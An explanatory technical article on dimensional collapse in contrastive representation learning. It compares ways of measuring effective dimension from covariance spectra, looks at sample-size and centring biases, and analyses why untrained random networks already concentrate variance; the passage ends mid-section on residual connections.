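# Dimensional collapse in contrastive learning: measuring effective dimension and what a low value implies

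## Contrastive learning and the two kinds of collapse

Contrastive learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The network turns each input, such as a photograph, into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Training moves the vectors of two versions of the same input closer together and those of different inputs apart. Another program can then classify or search the inputs by their vectors, and it needs far fewer labelled examples than if it started from raw pixels.

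These vectors may have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, yet they often vary along far fewer directions, which researchers call dimensional collapse. Most researchers treat it as a defect to repair, though it is less clear how often it is harmful.

### Encoders, projectors and pairs

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a simple example of contrastive learning. SimCLR takes a batch of unlabelled images and makes two random variants of each, called augmented views, by cropping, distorting the colours and blurring. Two views of the same image form a positive pair. Views of different images form negative pairs, even when both images show a dog, because the method has no labels.

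The encoder, a large network, maps each view to a vector h, called the representation. In the standard set-up, the encoder is a ResNet-50, a common type of image network, and h has 2,048 coordinates. A much smaller network, the projector, then maps h to a vector z with 128 coordinates, called the embedding. Only z enters the training loss. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the projector and use h.

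The vectors h and z hold different information. A linear classifier trained on h scored more than ten percentage points higher than one trained on z. Chen and colleagues also gave h and z the same number of coordinates and trained small networks to predict from each vector how an image had been altered. The networks predicted an image's rotation correctly 67.6% of the time from h but only 25.6% from z, where guessing gives 25%. This is probably because the loss falls when both views of an image get the same z, so z tends to lose whatever differs between views, while h can still keep it.

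Counting the dimensions of z therefore does not give the number of dimensions in h, and papers differ on which vector they mean by dimensional collapse. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim et al., 2023) describes it as a property of the projector's output, while *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Manna, Mandal et al., 2026) defines it on the encoder's output.

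CLIP, a model from OpenAI, applies the same idea to images and text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images, each with a text found alongside it on the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and a single learned matrix per encoder maps its output into a shared embedding space. Radford and colleagues noticed no difference in training efficiency when they tried a nonlinear projector instead. An image and its own text are a positive pair, and all other combinations in the batch are negative, so a batch of 32,768 pairs gives more than a billion negative combinations. CLIP's embeddings stay in use after training. To classify an image, one embeds the names of the candidate classes with the text encoder and picks the name whose embedding is closest to the image's.

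### InfoNCE and the temperature

Both systems use a form of the same loss, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, named InfoNCE. It scores how well one can pick the matching vector out of a set of candidates. In SimCLR's version the loss for a positive pair (i, j) is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

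The sum runs over every other embedding in the batch, including the true partner. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The fraction is a softmax and acts as the probability that z_j is the partner of z_i, so the loss is small when it is close to 1. A batch of 4,096 images gives 8,192 views, so each view has one partner among 8,191 candidates. Giving every candidate equal probability produces a loss of ln 8,191, or about 9.01. CLIP's loss averages two terms, one for finding the right text for each image and one for finding the right image for each text.

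In *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, Wang and Liu (2020) worked out the role of the temperature τ from the gradient, which determines how training changes each vector. The total push away from the negatives always equals the pull towards the partner, and τ controls how that push is divided among the negatives. Each negative's share is proportional to exp(sim/τ). If two negatives have similarities of 0.8 and 0.3 to a given view, the nearer one receives 2.7 times as much push as the farther one at τ = 0.5, and about 148 times as much at τ = 0.1.

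As the temperature τ approaches zero, only the single nearest negative counts, and Wang and Liu found that a network trained this way learns nothing useful. As τ grows without limit, all negatives count equally, and results on later tasks fall well short of those from ordinary training. Values in between involve a trade-off, because the nearest negatives are often images of the same kind of thing, and a low temperature drives them apart. The best setting that Chen and colleagues tried was 0.1, which gave 64.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. At 0.05 the network did better at the training task, picking out partners correctly 90.5% of the time instead of 87.8%, but its accuracy on ImageNet dropped to 59.7%.

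CLIP learns the temperature τ during training instead of fixing it in advance. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and kept it from falling below 0.01, since lower values made training unstable.

### The covariance matrix and its spectrum

To see how many directions a set of vectors uses, run the network on N inputs and collect the N output vectors, each with d coordinates. The number d is the nominal dimension. Write z̄ for the average of the vectors. The covariance matrix C then has this entry in row a and column b, where the subscripts a and b pick out single coordinates of a vector and n runs over the inputs:

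$$C_{ab} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} (z_{n,a} - \bar{z}_a)(z_{n,b} - \bar{z}_b)$$

The covariance matrix is a d × d table. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates, and its off-diagonal entries measure how much each pair of coordinates varies together.

The diagonal of C alone can mislead because it leaves out the correlations between coordinates. If two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99, the points lie almost on one slanted line. The eigenvalues of C show this. Every covariance matrix has d mutually perpendicular principal directions, each with an eigenvalue equal to the variance of the points along it. In the example, the eigenvalues are 1.99 along the line and 0.01 across it, which add up to the total variance of 2. The list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest is called the spectrum.

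Many papers report singular values instead of eigenvalues. The two are equal for a covariance matrix, but some papers take the singular values of the N-by-d matrix of the vectors themselves. If the vectors are centred, each eigenvalue of C is the square of one of these singular values, divided by N. A tenfold drop in the singular values is then a hundredfold drop in the eigenvalues, so two plots of the same vectors can look quite different. Centred vectors from N inputs span at most N − 1 dimensions, so when N ≤ d, some eigenvalues are zero whatever the network does.

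### Complete and dimensional collapse

In complete collapse, the network maps all inputs to the same vector, so every eigenvalue of C is zero and the vectors are useless. A loss that only pulls positive pairs together can lead to this, because a constant output matches every pair perfectly. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, prove that a constant encoder reaches zero loss, the lowest possible value, when training has no negative pairs and no other safeguard against collapse. With negative pairs, a constant encoder is no longer the best solution, and under InfoNCE it does no better than guessing which candidate is the positive.

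In dimensional collapse, the vectors differ from one another but occupy only part of the space. Manna and colleagues define it as the case where all eigenvalues after the largest r are at or below a small threshold ε, with r smaller than both N and the nominal dimension. They use a threshold because no variance is exactly zero in practice, so any count of dimensions depends on how small a variance one chooses to ignore.

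Vectors can avoid complete collapse and still undergo dimensional collapse. For example, points in three-dimensional space might be spread evenly over a flat disc of radius 1. No two points coincide, so the inputs remain distinguishable, but the points have no variance perpendicular to the disc. The eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.

InfoNCE penalises such flatness only a little. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so points on a disc centred on the origin are equivalent to points on a circle. If the two views of each image coincide exactly, τ is 0.1 and each view has 8,190 negatives, the loss is 9.01 when all embeddings sit at a single point, about 6.95 when they are spread evenly around a circle, and about 6.02 when they are spread over the whole sphere. Spreading the embeddings around a circle therefore achieves more than two thirds of the drop from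 the point to the sphere. At very high temperatures the difference between the circle and the sphere vanishes, because the loss then depends only on the average similarity between embeddings, which is zero for both.

If all the embeddings lie in one plane, the repulsion between negatives also doesn't move them out of it. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) shows that the InfoNCE gradient for each embedding is a weighted sum of differences between embeddings. These differences are all parallel to the plane, so the gradient is too. Real embeddings are never perfectly flat, but when they lie close to a plane, the part of the gradient pointing out of it is correspondingly small.

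*Rethinking The Uniformity Metric in Self-Supervised Learning* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies Wang and Isola's popular score for how evenly embeddings cover a sphere. The score depends only on the distances between points, so appending any number of zeros to every vector leaves it unchanged, even though the vectors then fill a much smaller share of the space. The same holds for InfoNCE, which depends on the embeddings only through their similarities to each other.

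The push also weakens as embeddings draw together. Giakoumoglou and colleagues show that once all similarities approach 1, all negatives weigh the same and the loss no longer favors any direction for separating them. In their experiments with a small network and a small image collection, contrastive training combined with a second objective reached 51.6% accuracy, and 55.0% when they added an explicit penalty on collapse. The gap is modest, and the experiments do not show whether it would persist at larger scale.

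### How researchers test quality

The usual test of a representation's quality is the linear probe. Researchers freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on its representations of labelled examples, and measure accuracy on new examples. Because the classifier is so simple, high accuracy means that the representations already separate the classes well. SimCLR's ResNet-50 reached 69.3% accuracy in this test on ImageNet's thousand classes.

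A linear probe can miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a network on recorded speech, then trained classifiers to identify speech sounds from its representations. The linear probe scored 64.6%, but a classifier with one hidden layer reached 72.5%, close to the 74.6% of a network trained on labels from the start.

The nearest-neighbour test requires no training. It labels a new image by a vote among the labelled images whose representations have the highest cosine similarity to its own. Balestriero and colleagues recommend it because it is fast and light and has few settings to tune. The test depends directly on distances between representations, whereas a linear probe can learn to give extra weight to a direction with small variance.

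Transfer tests measure how well a representation works on data unlike its training data. Chen and colleagues trained their largest SimCLR network on ImageNet without labels, then fitted linear classifiers for twelve other image datasets. They did the same with an identical network trained on ImageNet with labels. SimCLR was more accurate at classifying food (76.9% against 75.2%) but much less accurate at classifying car models (60.0% against 68.8%), so a ranking of representations can depend on the task. Some researchers also fine-tune the whole encoder, meaning they continue training it on the new task, but this changes the representation being evaluated.

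Hua, Wang and colleagues named dimensional collapse in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) and used linear probes to compare the two kinds of collapse. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, using only positive pairs. They first used embeddings with two coordinates so they could plot the results. Plain training sent all embeddings to one point. Rescaling each coordinate to a fixed variance spread them out, but only along a line. Whitening, which also removes the correlation between coordinates, made them fill the plane. Hua and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 128 coordinates.

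| Treatment of the embeddings | Probe accuracy, 2 coordinates | Probe accuracy, 128 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| None (complete collapse) | 28.56% | 35.44% |
| Fixed variance (dimensional collapse) | 69.52% | 70.85% |
| Whitening | 72.45% | 84.41% |

In the 128-coordinate run with fixed variance, the average absolute correlation between coordinates was 0.99. If every pair had a correlation of exactly 0.99, one direction would hold 99% of the variance. The probe still scored 70.85%, about twice as high as after complete collapse. Whitening raised the score by more than 13 points, which suggests that dimensional collapse hurts performance. But whitening changes the whole course of training, so the experiment cannot show that the number of dimensions caused the gain.

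Giakoumoglou and colleagues treat low effective rank, one measure of how many directions the representations use, and low probe accuracy as separate failures, and report that either can occur without the other. So when a network's effective dimension is low, we need to find out where the low value comes from and whether it helps predict how well the representation will work on a later task. The untrained network, the loss, the augmentations and the choice of layer could each be responsible for the low value.

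## Measuring effective dimension: one spectrum, several answers

Suppose a network outputs vectors with eight coordinates, and the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are 16, 9, 4, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The nominal dimension is 8, but the vectors vary along only four directions, and the first direction accounts for more than half of the variance. The usual measures of effective dimension range from 1.88 to 4 for this spectrum, mainly because they give different weight to small eigenvalues.

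λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues in decreasing order, and σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of the N-by-d matrix of vectors. For centred vectors, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, so here they are in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2 : 1.

### Rank and threshold dimension

The rank is the number of non-zero eigenvalues, here 4. Rounding errors on a computer turn most exact zeros into tiny positive numbers, so programs compute a numerical rank, which counts only the singular values above a tolerance. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *RankMe*, give a standard rule, under which σₖ counts if

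$$\sigma_k > \varepsilon \cdot \max(N, d) \cdot \sigma_1$$

with ε around 10⁻⁷ for 32-bit numbers. For 25,600 vectors of 2,048 coordinates the tolerance is 0.00256 of the largest singular value, or about 7 millionths of the largest variance. A direction can therefore hold almost no variance and still count as a full dimension. If noise gave each of the four empty directions in the example a variance of 0.001, the numerical rank would jump from 4 to 8.

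The threshold dimension is the smallest number of leading directions that hold a chosen share γ of the variance:

$$d_\gamma = \min \Big\{ k : \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d} \ge \gamma \Big\}$$

Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt*, define dimensional collapse through this number and set γ to 99%. In the example, the leading directions cumulatively hold 53.3%, 83.3%, 96.7% and 100% of the variance, so the threshold dimension is 2 at 80%, 3 at 95% and 4 at 99%. The data give no reason to prefer one share over another, and Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, describes such cut-offs as often arbitrary. Using shares of the singular values σ would also change the result. The first three singular values hold 90% of the total, so the 95% dimension would be 4 instead of 3.

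### Effective rank

Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a smoother measure in 2007. They worked on signal processing problems in which one adjusts parameters until a matrix loses rank, and ordinary optimisation methods cannot minimise a quantity that moves in whole steps. Their measure divides each singular value by the sum of all of them and takes the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

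$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the entropy is ln k and the effective rank is k. Roy and Vetterli prove that the effective rank lies between 1 and the matrix's rank, and that multiplying the matrix by a constant does not change it.

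The definition works for any matrix, so researchers have to choose one. The singular values of the covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, 16, 9, 4 and 1, which give an effective rank of 2.94. For the matrix of vectors, the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which give an effective rank of 3.60. Garrido and colleagues use the matrix of vectors and call the result RankMe. *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* (2025), a study of the human visual cortex, cites the same 2007 definition but applies it to the eigenvalues. Two papers can therefore report different effective ranks for the same vectors.

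Square roots narrow the gap between large and small values, so RankMe is never lower than the eigenvalue version and is more sensitive to low-variance directions. The noise that doubled the numerical rank adds only 0.013% to the total variance, but it would raise RankMe from 3.60 to 3.85. The eigenvalue version would stay at 2.94.

Roy and Vetterli also interpret the effective rank as the average number of coefficients per vector that matter when approximating products of many independent random vectors. Their argument assumes that the vectors' variances along the principal directions are proportional to the shares p. For a network's outputs, the eigenvalue version satisfies this assumption. RankMe's 3.60 would be the right count for different vectors, with variances of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

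Published formulas also contain errors. *Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and Perozzi, 2023) omits the exponential from RankMe, which would give 1.28 for the example instead of 3.60.

### Participation ratio and stable rank

The participation ratio is common in neuroscience, where researchers use it to count the dimensions in the joint activity of many neurons:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

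In the example, the participation ratio is 900/354, or 2.54. Like the effective rank, it equals k when k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) recommends it over the rank because a tiny extra eigenvalue barely changes it. The paper also cites evidence that, when the participation ratio is k, the k largest eigenvalues typically hold 70–80% of the variance. In the example, the top two already hold 83%.

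The stable rank is simpler still:

$$\mathrm{SR} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\lambda_1}$$

Here it is 30/16, or 1.88. Numerical analysts use it to work out how many rows of a large matrix to sample to approximate the whole. He and Ozay introduced the same ratio to machine learning in 2022 under the name NESum, as a measure of how close vectors are to being whitened. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, note that the two are identical once the mean is subtracted. *Whitening Consistently Improves Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) uses the reciprocal, called anisotropy, which is 0.53 in the example.

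The stable rank depends only on the largest eigenvalue and the sum of all the eigenvalues. A spectrum of 16 and 14 has a stable rank of 1.88, and so does a spectrum of 16 followed by fourteen ones, even though the first has variance in only 2 directions and the second in 15.

Papers name these measures inconsistently, so a reader who wants to compare two papers has to compare their formulas. Zhang and colleagues use "effective dimension" for the threshold dimension, while Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, uses it for the participation ratio. Tsitsulin and colleagues note that people also call the stable rank "effective rank" or "intrinsic dimension".

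### Why the measures disagree

Most of these measures belong to one family. Let p now stand for the eigenvalue shares, λᵢ divided by the total variance, and define

$$D_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^q\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

Over the non-zero shares, D equals the rank at q = 0 and the participation ratio at q = 2. It approaches the exponential of the entropy as q approaches 1, and the stable rank as q goes to infinity. Raising a share to a high power makes small shares negligible, so D never increases as q increases. For any spectrum, the stable rank is therefore at most the participation ratio, which is at most the effective rank on eigenvalues, which is at most the rank. RankMe falls between the effective rank on eigenvalues and the rank.

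The measures always fall in this order, but they can disagree about which of two representations has more dimensions. For example, suppose one spectrum has one eigenvalue of 50 and fifty eigenvalues of 1, and another has ten eigenvalues of 10. Both have a total variance of 100.

| Measure | 16, 9, 4, 1 | One 50, fifty 1s | Ten 10s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 4 | 51 | 10 |
| Threshold dimension, 95% | 3 | 46 | 10 |
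| Threshold dimension, 99% | 4 | 50 | 10 |
| RankMe (square roots of eigenvalues) | 3.60 | 44.8 | 10 |
| Effective rank on eigenvalues | 2.94 | 14.1 | 10 |
| Participation ratio | 2.54 | 3.92 | 10 |
| Stable rank | 1.88 | 2.00 | 10 |

The spectrum with one dominant direction has more than four times as many dimensions as the flat one under RankMe, but a fifth as many under the stable rank. The choice between the two measures depends on whether the fifty weak directions are useful. A linear probe can exploit weak directions more easily than a nearest-neighbour search can, but the spectrum does not show whether a direction carries signal or noise.

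### The slope of the spectrum

Another approach measures how fast the eigenvalues fall. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) models the spectrum as a power law, in which the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−α). The larger α is, the more the variance is concentrated in a few directions. In the same year, Agrawal and colleagues turned α into a quality measure, α-ReQ. They argued that representations are best when α is close to 1, based partly on a theoretical result about linear regression.

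To estimate α, one plots the logarithm of each eigenvalue against the logarithm of its position and fits a straight line, whose slope is −α. The fit excludes zero eigenvalues because zero has no logarithm. In the example, the four positive eigenvalues give α = 1.85, while the first three alone give 1.22 and the last three give 3.09. Fitting singular values instead of eigenvalues halves every α, so 1.85 becomes 0.92. An author who expects good representations to have α near 1 would then judge the same spectrum quite differently.

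A line fitted to four points is unreliable, but the same problem occurs with real networks. Arputharaj and colleagues fitted the line from the tenth eigenvalue to 90% of the way along the spectrum for 260 vision models, then repeated the analysis with other ranges. On a dataset of flower photographs, the correlation between α and accuracy was +0.31 with their usual range and −0.29 when the fit stopped halfway along the spectrum. Both correlations were statistically significant, and they found no theoretical reason to prefer either range. *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* also starts at the tenth eigenvalue, but stops at about the hundredth.

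A straight line may also be the wrong shape. Garrido and colleagues found that a power law fits the spectrum well when the embeddings have not collapsed and poorly when they have, because collapsed spectra have a plateau followed by a drop. α-ReQ is therefore least reliable for collapsed networks, which matter most in a study of collapse. One precaution is to report how well the line fits, for instance with R², the share of variation it explains. R² is 0.85 for the example. In *Reading Between the Layers* (2026), this goodness of fit was a better indicator of the quality of a network's layers than α was.

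### Spectral shape and nominal dimension

Arputharaj and colleagues used artificial power-law spectra to test how three measures respond to a spectrum's shape and size. They varied α from −2 to 2 and d from 100 to 5,000, and sorted each spectrum in decreasing order, so a negative α produces a long, nearly flat stretch followed by a steep fall. They included negative values of α because the resulting spectra resemble those of real networks with about 1,000 coordinates.

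Besides RankMe and NESum, they tested the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest non-zero one. A high value means small changes in the data can greatly change the solution of a linear fit. The condition number is 4 in the worked example, but this is not a count of dimensions.

RankMe and NESum both peaked at α = 0, where all eigenvalues are equal, for every d. Near this peak, NESum changed sharply while RankMe changed little. The condition number was almost uninformative near α = 0 and most sensitive at extreme values of α. It takes the same value for α and −α because reversing the order of the eigenvalues doesn't change the ratio of the largest to the smallest.

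RankMe and NESum tend to be higher for networks with more coordinates (larger d). To compare networks of different sizes, Tsitsulin and colleagues divide RankMe by d, and Arputharaj and colleagues extend this to the other measures. The next table applies the formulas to three of the shapes.

| α | d | RankMe / d | NESum / d | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 10 |
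| −1 | 5,000 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 71 |
| 0 | 100 or 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.84 | 0.052 | 10 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.76 | 0.0018 | 71 |

Dividing by d works when α is zero or negative, because both measures then grow in proportion to d. It fails when α is positive. At α = 1, NESum rises only from about 5 to about 9 as d goes from 100 to 5,000, so its ratio to d falls from about 0.05 to about 0.002. α-ReQ treats this spectrum as ideal. At d = 5,000, its RankMe is about 3,800 and its NESum is about 9.

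Dividing by d can also reverse a comparison. A network with 512 coordinates and a RankMe of 400 scores 78% after division, while one with 2,048 coordinates and a RankMe of 800 scores 39%, despite having twice as many effective dimensions. The undivided RankMe is the better guide to how many directions a later classifier can use, and the divided value shows how much of the available space the network leaves unused.

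### Subtracting the mean

Neither RankMe's formula nor the covariance formula in *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* subtracts the average vector. When this average is far from zero, it acts like an extra direction with a large variance.

Suppose the mean vector in the example has a squared length of 400 and points along one of the four empty directions. The singular values are then in the ratio 20 : 4 : 3 : 2 : 1. RankMe falls from 3.60 to 2.90, the participation ratio from 2.54 to 1.15, and the stable rank from 1.88 to 1.08, although the spread of the vectors around their mean is unchanged. A shorter mean can raise RankMe. With a squared length of 16, RankMe rises from 3.60 to 4.54, because the mean adds a fifth direction about as strong as the first.

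Whether to subtract the mean depends on how the representations will be used. Adding the same vector to every representation makes no difference to a linear probe with an intercept, so the centred spectrum suits questions about linear probes. A large component shared by all vectors changes their cosine similarities, so for a search based on cosine similarity the uncentred spectrum is also informative, and the length of the mean is worth reporting separately.

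### Sample size

Measuring too few inputs lowers the participation ratio. To see why, note that the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the average of (zᵢ · zⱼ)² over all pairs of centred vectors. In a sample of N vectors, one pair in N consists of a vector with itself, and its squared product is far larger than that of two unrelated vectors. These self-pairs inflate the denominator of the participation ratio. If all vectors have similar lengths, the result is approximately

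$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}$$

Chun and colleagues derive this law with an extra 1/Q term for recordings that cover only Q neurons from a much larger population. In an artificial network, researchers can usually read every coordinate, so that term drops out.

For data with equal variance in all 512 directions, the formula becomes d/(1 + d/N). A thousand samples give a participation ratio of about 339, ten thousand give 487, and 25,600 give 502. With a thousand samples, a researcher could conclude that a third of the dimensions had collapsed when none had. The bias hardly matters when the true value is small. With the 2,000 samples Yadav uses, a true participation ratio of 4 would come out as 3.99, but a true value of 500 would come out as 400. Small samples therefore understate the differences between networks, with the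 largest errors for the least collapsed ones.

Chun and colleagues remove most of the bias by averaging only over groups of two or more distinct inputs. They tested this on Meta's language model Llama 3, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages and vectors of 4,096 coordinates. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary participation ratio was much too low in every layer. It still showed dimension rising towards the middle layers and then falling, but the corrected version showed finer differences between layers.

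Other measures need large samples too. Garrido and colleagues found that 10,000 images gave more than 95% of the final RankMe for embeddings with 2,048 coordinates, and they used 25,600 in practice. Tsitsulin and colleagues compared samples of ImageNet with the full training set and found that RankMe and the stable rank needed 16,384 images to come within 5% of the full value, NESum needed 32,768, and the condition number needed 65,536. α-ReQ was not within 5% even with 65,536.

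### Layer and inputs

Measurements at different layers provide different information. Garrido and colleagues compute RankMe on the projector's output embeddings, because they study networks during and after training and have access to the projector. Arputharaj and colleagues compute it on the encoder's representation, since public model collections usually include only the encoder. *Whitening Consistently Improves Self-Supervised Learning* also measures at the encoder, although Hua and colleagues had earlier measured the correlation between coordinates at the projector's output.

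The measured dimension also depends on the inputs. Garrido and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet and measured their embeddings on other image collections. RankMe was about half as large on the new images, while the numerical rank was almost unchanged. The researchers suggest that some features are rarer in the new images, so the corresponding singular values shrink but don't reach zero. A low value can therefore reflect a narrow set of inputs, and the same network may look less collapsed on more varied ones.

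Garrido and colleagues also found that an embedding's RankMe can exceed the number of coordinates that went into the projector. In networks with 2,048-dimensional representations and 8,192-dimensional embeddings, some of the embeddings had a RankMe above 2,048. This can happen because the projector is nonlinear, so it can bend a 2,048-dimensional set of points into a curved surface that extends along more than 2,048 straight directions. Garrido and colleagues cap such values at 2,048.

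### Intrinsic dimension

All the measures so far are linear, meaning they concern variance along straight directions. Intrinsic dimension is instead the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface where the data lie, which may be curved.

Effective dimension measured from the spectrum can be much larger than intrinsic dimension. Suppose t is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2π, and each t is mapped to the 512-coordinate vector (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 256t, sin 256t). Every coordinate has variance 0.5 and no two coordinates are correlated, so all 512 eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are equal. The rank, RankMe, participation ratio and stable rank are therefore all 512. But t alone determines the whole vector, so the intrinsic dimension is 1.

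The effective dimension can also be lower than the intrinsic dimension. Del Giudice gives the example of a solid ellipsoid that is much longer in one direction than in the other two. Locating a point inside it takes three coordinates, so its intrinsic dimension is 3, but its effective dimension by an entropy-based measure is 1.5.

A popular estimator of intrinsic dimension, TwoNN, uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a surface of dimension m, the probability that r₂/r₁ exceeds x is x raised to the power −m. The median ratio is therefore 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane and 1.07 in ten dimensions, because in high dimensions the closest neighbours are all at nearly the same distance. The best-fitting dimension for N points is

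$$\hat{m} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln (r_{2,i} / r_{1,i})}$$

TwoNN relies on neighbours being close together along the surface. A few hundred points on the winding curve would be too sparse, since a point's nearest neighbour would often lie on an unrelated stretch of the curve. Noise can also distort the estimate because it spreads points in every direction at very short distances. Chun and colleagues found that TwoNN greatly overestimated the dimension of artificial data with added noise. Arputharaj and colleagues note that it tends to underestimate dimensions above about 20. Their estimates for the same model and dataset varied by a median of 7.6% between batches of images.

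A representation can have both a high effective rank and a low intrinsic dimension. Arputharaj and colleagues found across 260 models that the two can relate to accuracy in opposite directions, so a paper that reports only a "dimension" omits an essential detail, which is the measure it used.

### How to measure a model

1. Choose the layer. For questions about later tasks, use the encoder's output, and use the embeddings for questions about the loss. Note the nominal dimension d.
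2. Run the network on at least 10d varied inputs, without augmentation. Even for data with equal variance in all directions, the participation ratio will then be only about 9% too low.
3. Subtract the mean, and note its squared length next to the total variance.
4. Compute all the eigenvalues and plot them on a logarithmic scale. A plateau followed by a cliff rules out a power-law fit.
5. Report one measure that emphasises the large eigenvalues, such as the participation ratio, and one that emphasises the small ones, such as RankMe. Give the formulas, and state whether they use eigenvalues or singular values and whether the vectors are centred.
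6. Repeat the calculation on half the inputs. If a number moves by more than a few per cent, collect more data or use the estimator from Chun and colleagues.
7. Estimate the intrinsic dimension separately if the shape of the data matters, and do so at several sample sizes.

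## Untrained CLIP: why a random network already has few effective dimensions

A network can have few effective dimensions before training begins. Zhang and colleagues ran photographs and human-written captions from the MS-COCO dataset through the two encoders of a CLIP model with random weights. The embeddings had 512 coordinates, but 25 directions accounted for 99% of the variance in the image embeddings, and 230 did so for the caption embeddings.

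These threshold dimensions also limit the participation ratio, which is at most k/γ² when k directions hold a share γ of the variance. It was therefore at most 25.5 for the images and 235 for the captions.

The model had not yet trained on anything, so the contrastive loss cannot be the cause. The inputs may be part of the cause. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours, so photographs already vary much more along some directions than others. To remove this factor, Zhang and colleagues simulated a network of random 512 × 512 matrices, each followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They fed it 1,000 vectors of independent Gaussian coordinates and measured the outputs after every five layers. The threshold dimension still fell as the network got deeper.

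In an untrained network, the random weight matrices stretch some directions more than others, and the ReLUs push all the outputs towards a common direction. Only the first effect necessarily reduces the number of directions in which the outputs vary around their mean.

### How random matrices concentrate variance

Multiplying a vector by a d × d matrix W whose entries are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1/d preserves the vector's squared length on average over random choices of W. But when d is large, the singular values of any particular W range from almost 0 to about 2, so W multiplies the variance along some directions by nearly 4 and almost erases it along others.

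The participation ratio after each layer follows from two sums. Write tr C for the sum of the diagonal entries of the covariance matrix C, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. The participation ratio is (tr C)²/tr(C²). A linear layer changes C into C′ = WCWᵀ, and averaging over W gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}(C') = \mathrm{tr}(C), \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}(C'^2) = \Big(1+\frac{1}{d}\Big)\,\mathrm{tr}(C^2) + \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,C)^2}{d}$$

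Suppose the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, so that tr C and tr(C²) both equal d. The first sum stays at about d. The last term of the second formula then adds about d to tr(C²) at every layer, so after L layers tr(C²) is about (L + 1)d and

$$\mathrm{PR}_L \approx \frac{d^2}{(L+1)\,d} = \frac{d}{L+1}$$

After the first layer, the covariance matrix is C = WWᵀ, and tr(C²) is the sum of its squared entries. The d diagonal entries are close to 1 and contribute about d. The extra d comes from the roughly d² off-diagonal entries, which are chance correlations with a typical size of 1/√d, so each contributes about 1/d when squared.

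At d = 512, the participation ratio is 256 after one layer, 128 after three, 64 after seven and 32 after fifteen. The threshold dimension, the number of directions needed to hold 99% of the variance, falls more slowly at first and is still about 395 after one layer.

The formula has limits. It assumes linear layers and a depth far below the width. At fifteen layers, the small terms that it leaves out change the answer only from 32 to 31.6. When the depth becomes comparable to the width, individual networks differ widely from the average. It also assumes evenly spread inputs. For other inputs, each layer adds about 1/d to the reciprocal of the participation ratio:

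$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_L} \approx \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_0} + \frac{L}{d}$$

If the inputs have a participation ratio of 20, fifteen random layers of width 512 would lower it only to about 12.6. For data like photographs, whose variance is concentrated in a few directions, the inputs can affect the effective dimension more than the random layers do.

### Residual connections and batch normalisation

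Modern networks are not plain stacks of matrices. Most have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so a linear layer computes x + γWx, where γ sets the strength of the new part. The same calculation as before then gives an increase in 1/PR of

$$\frac{1}{d}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{(1+\gamma^2)^2}\Big)$$

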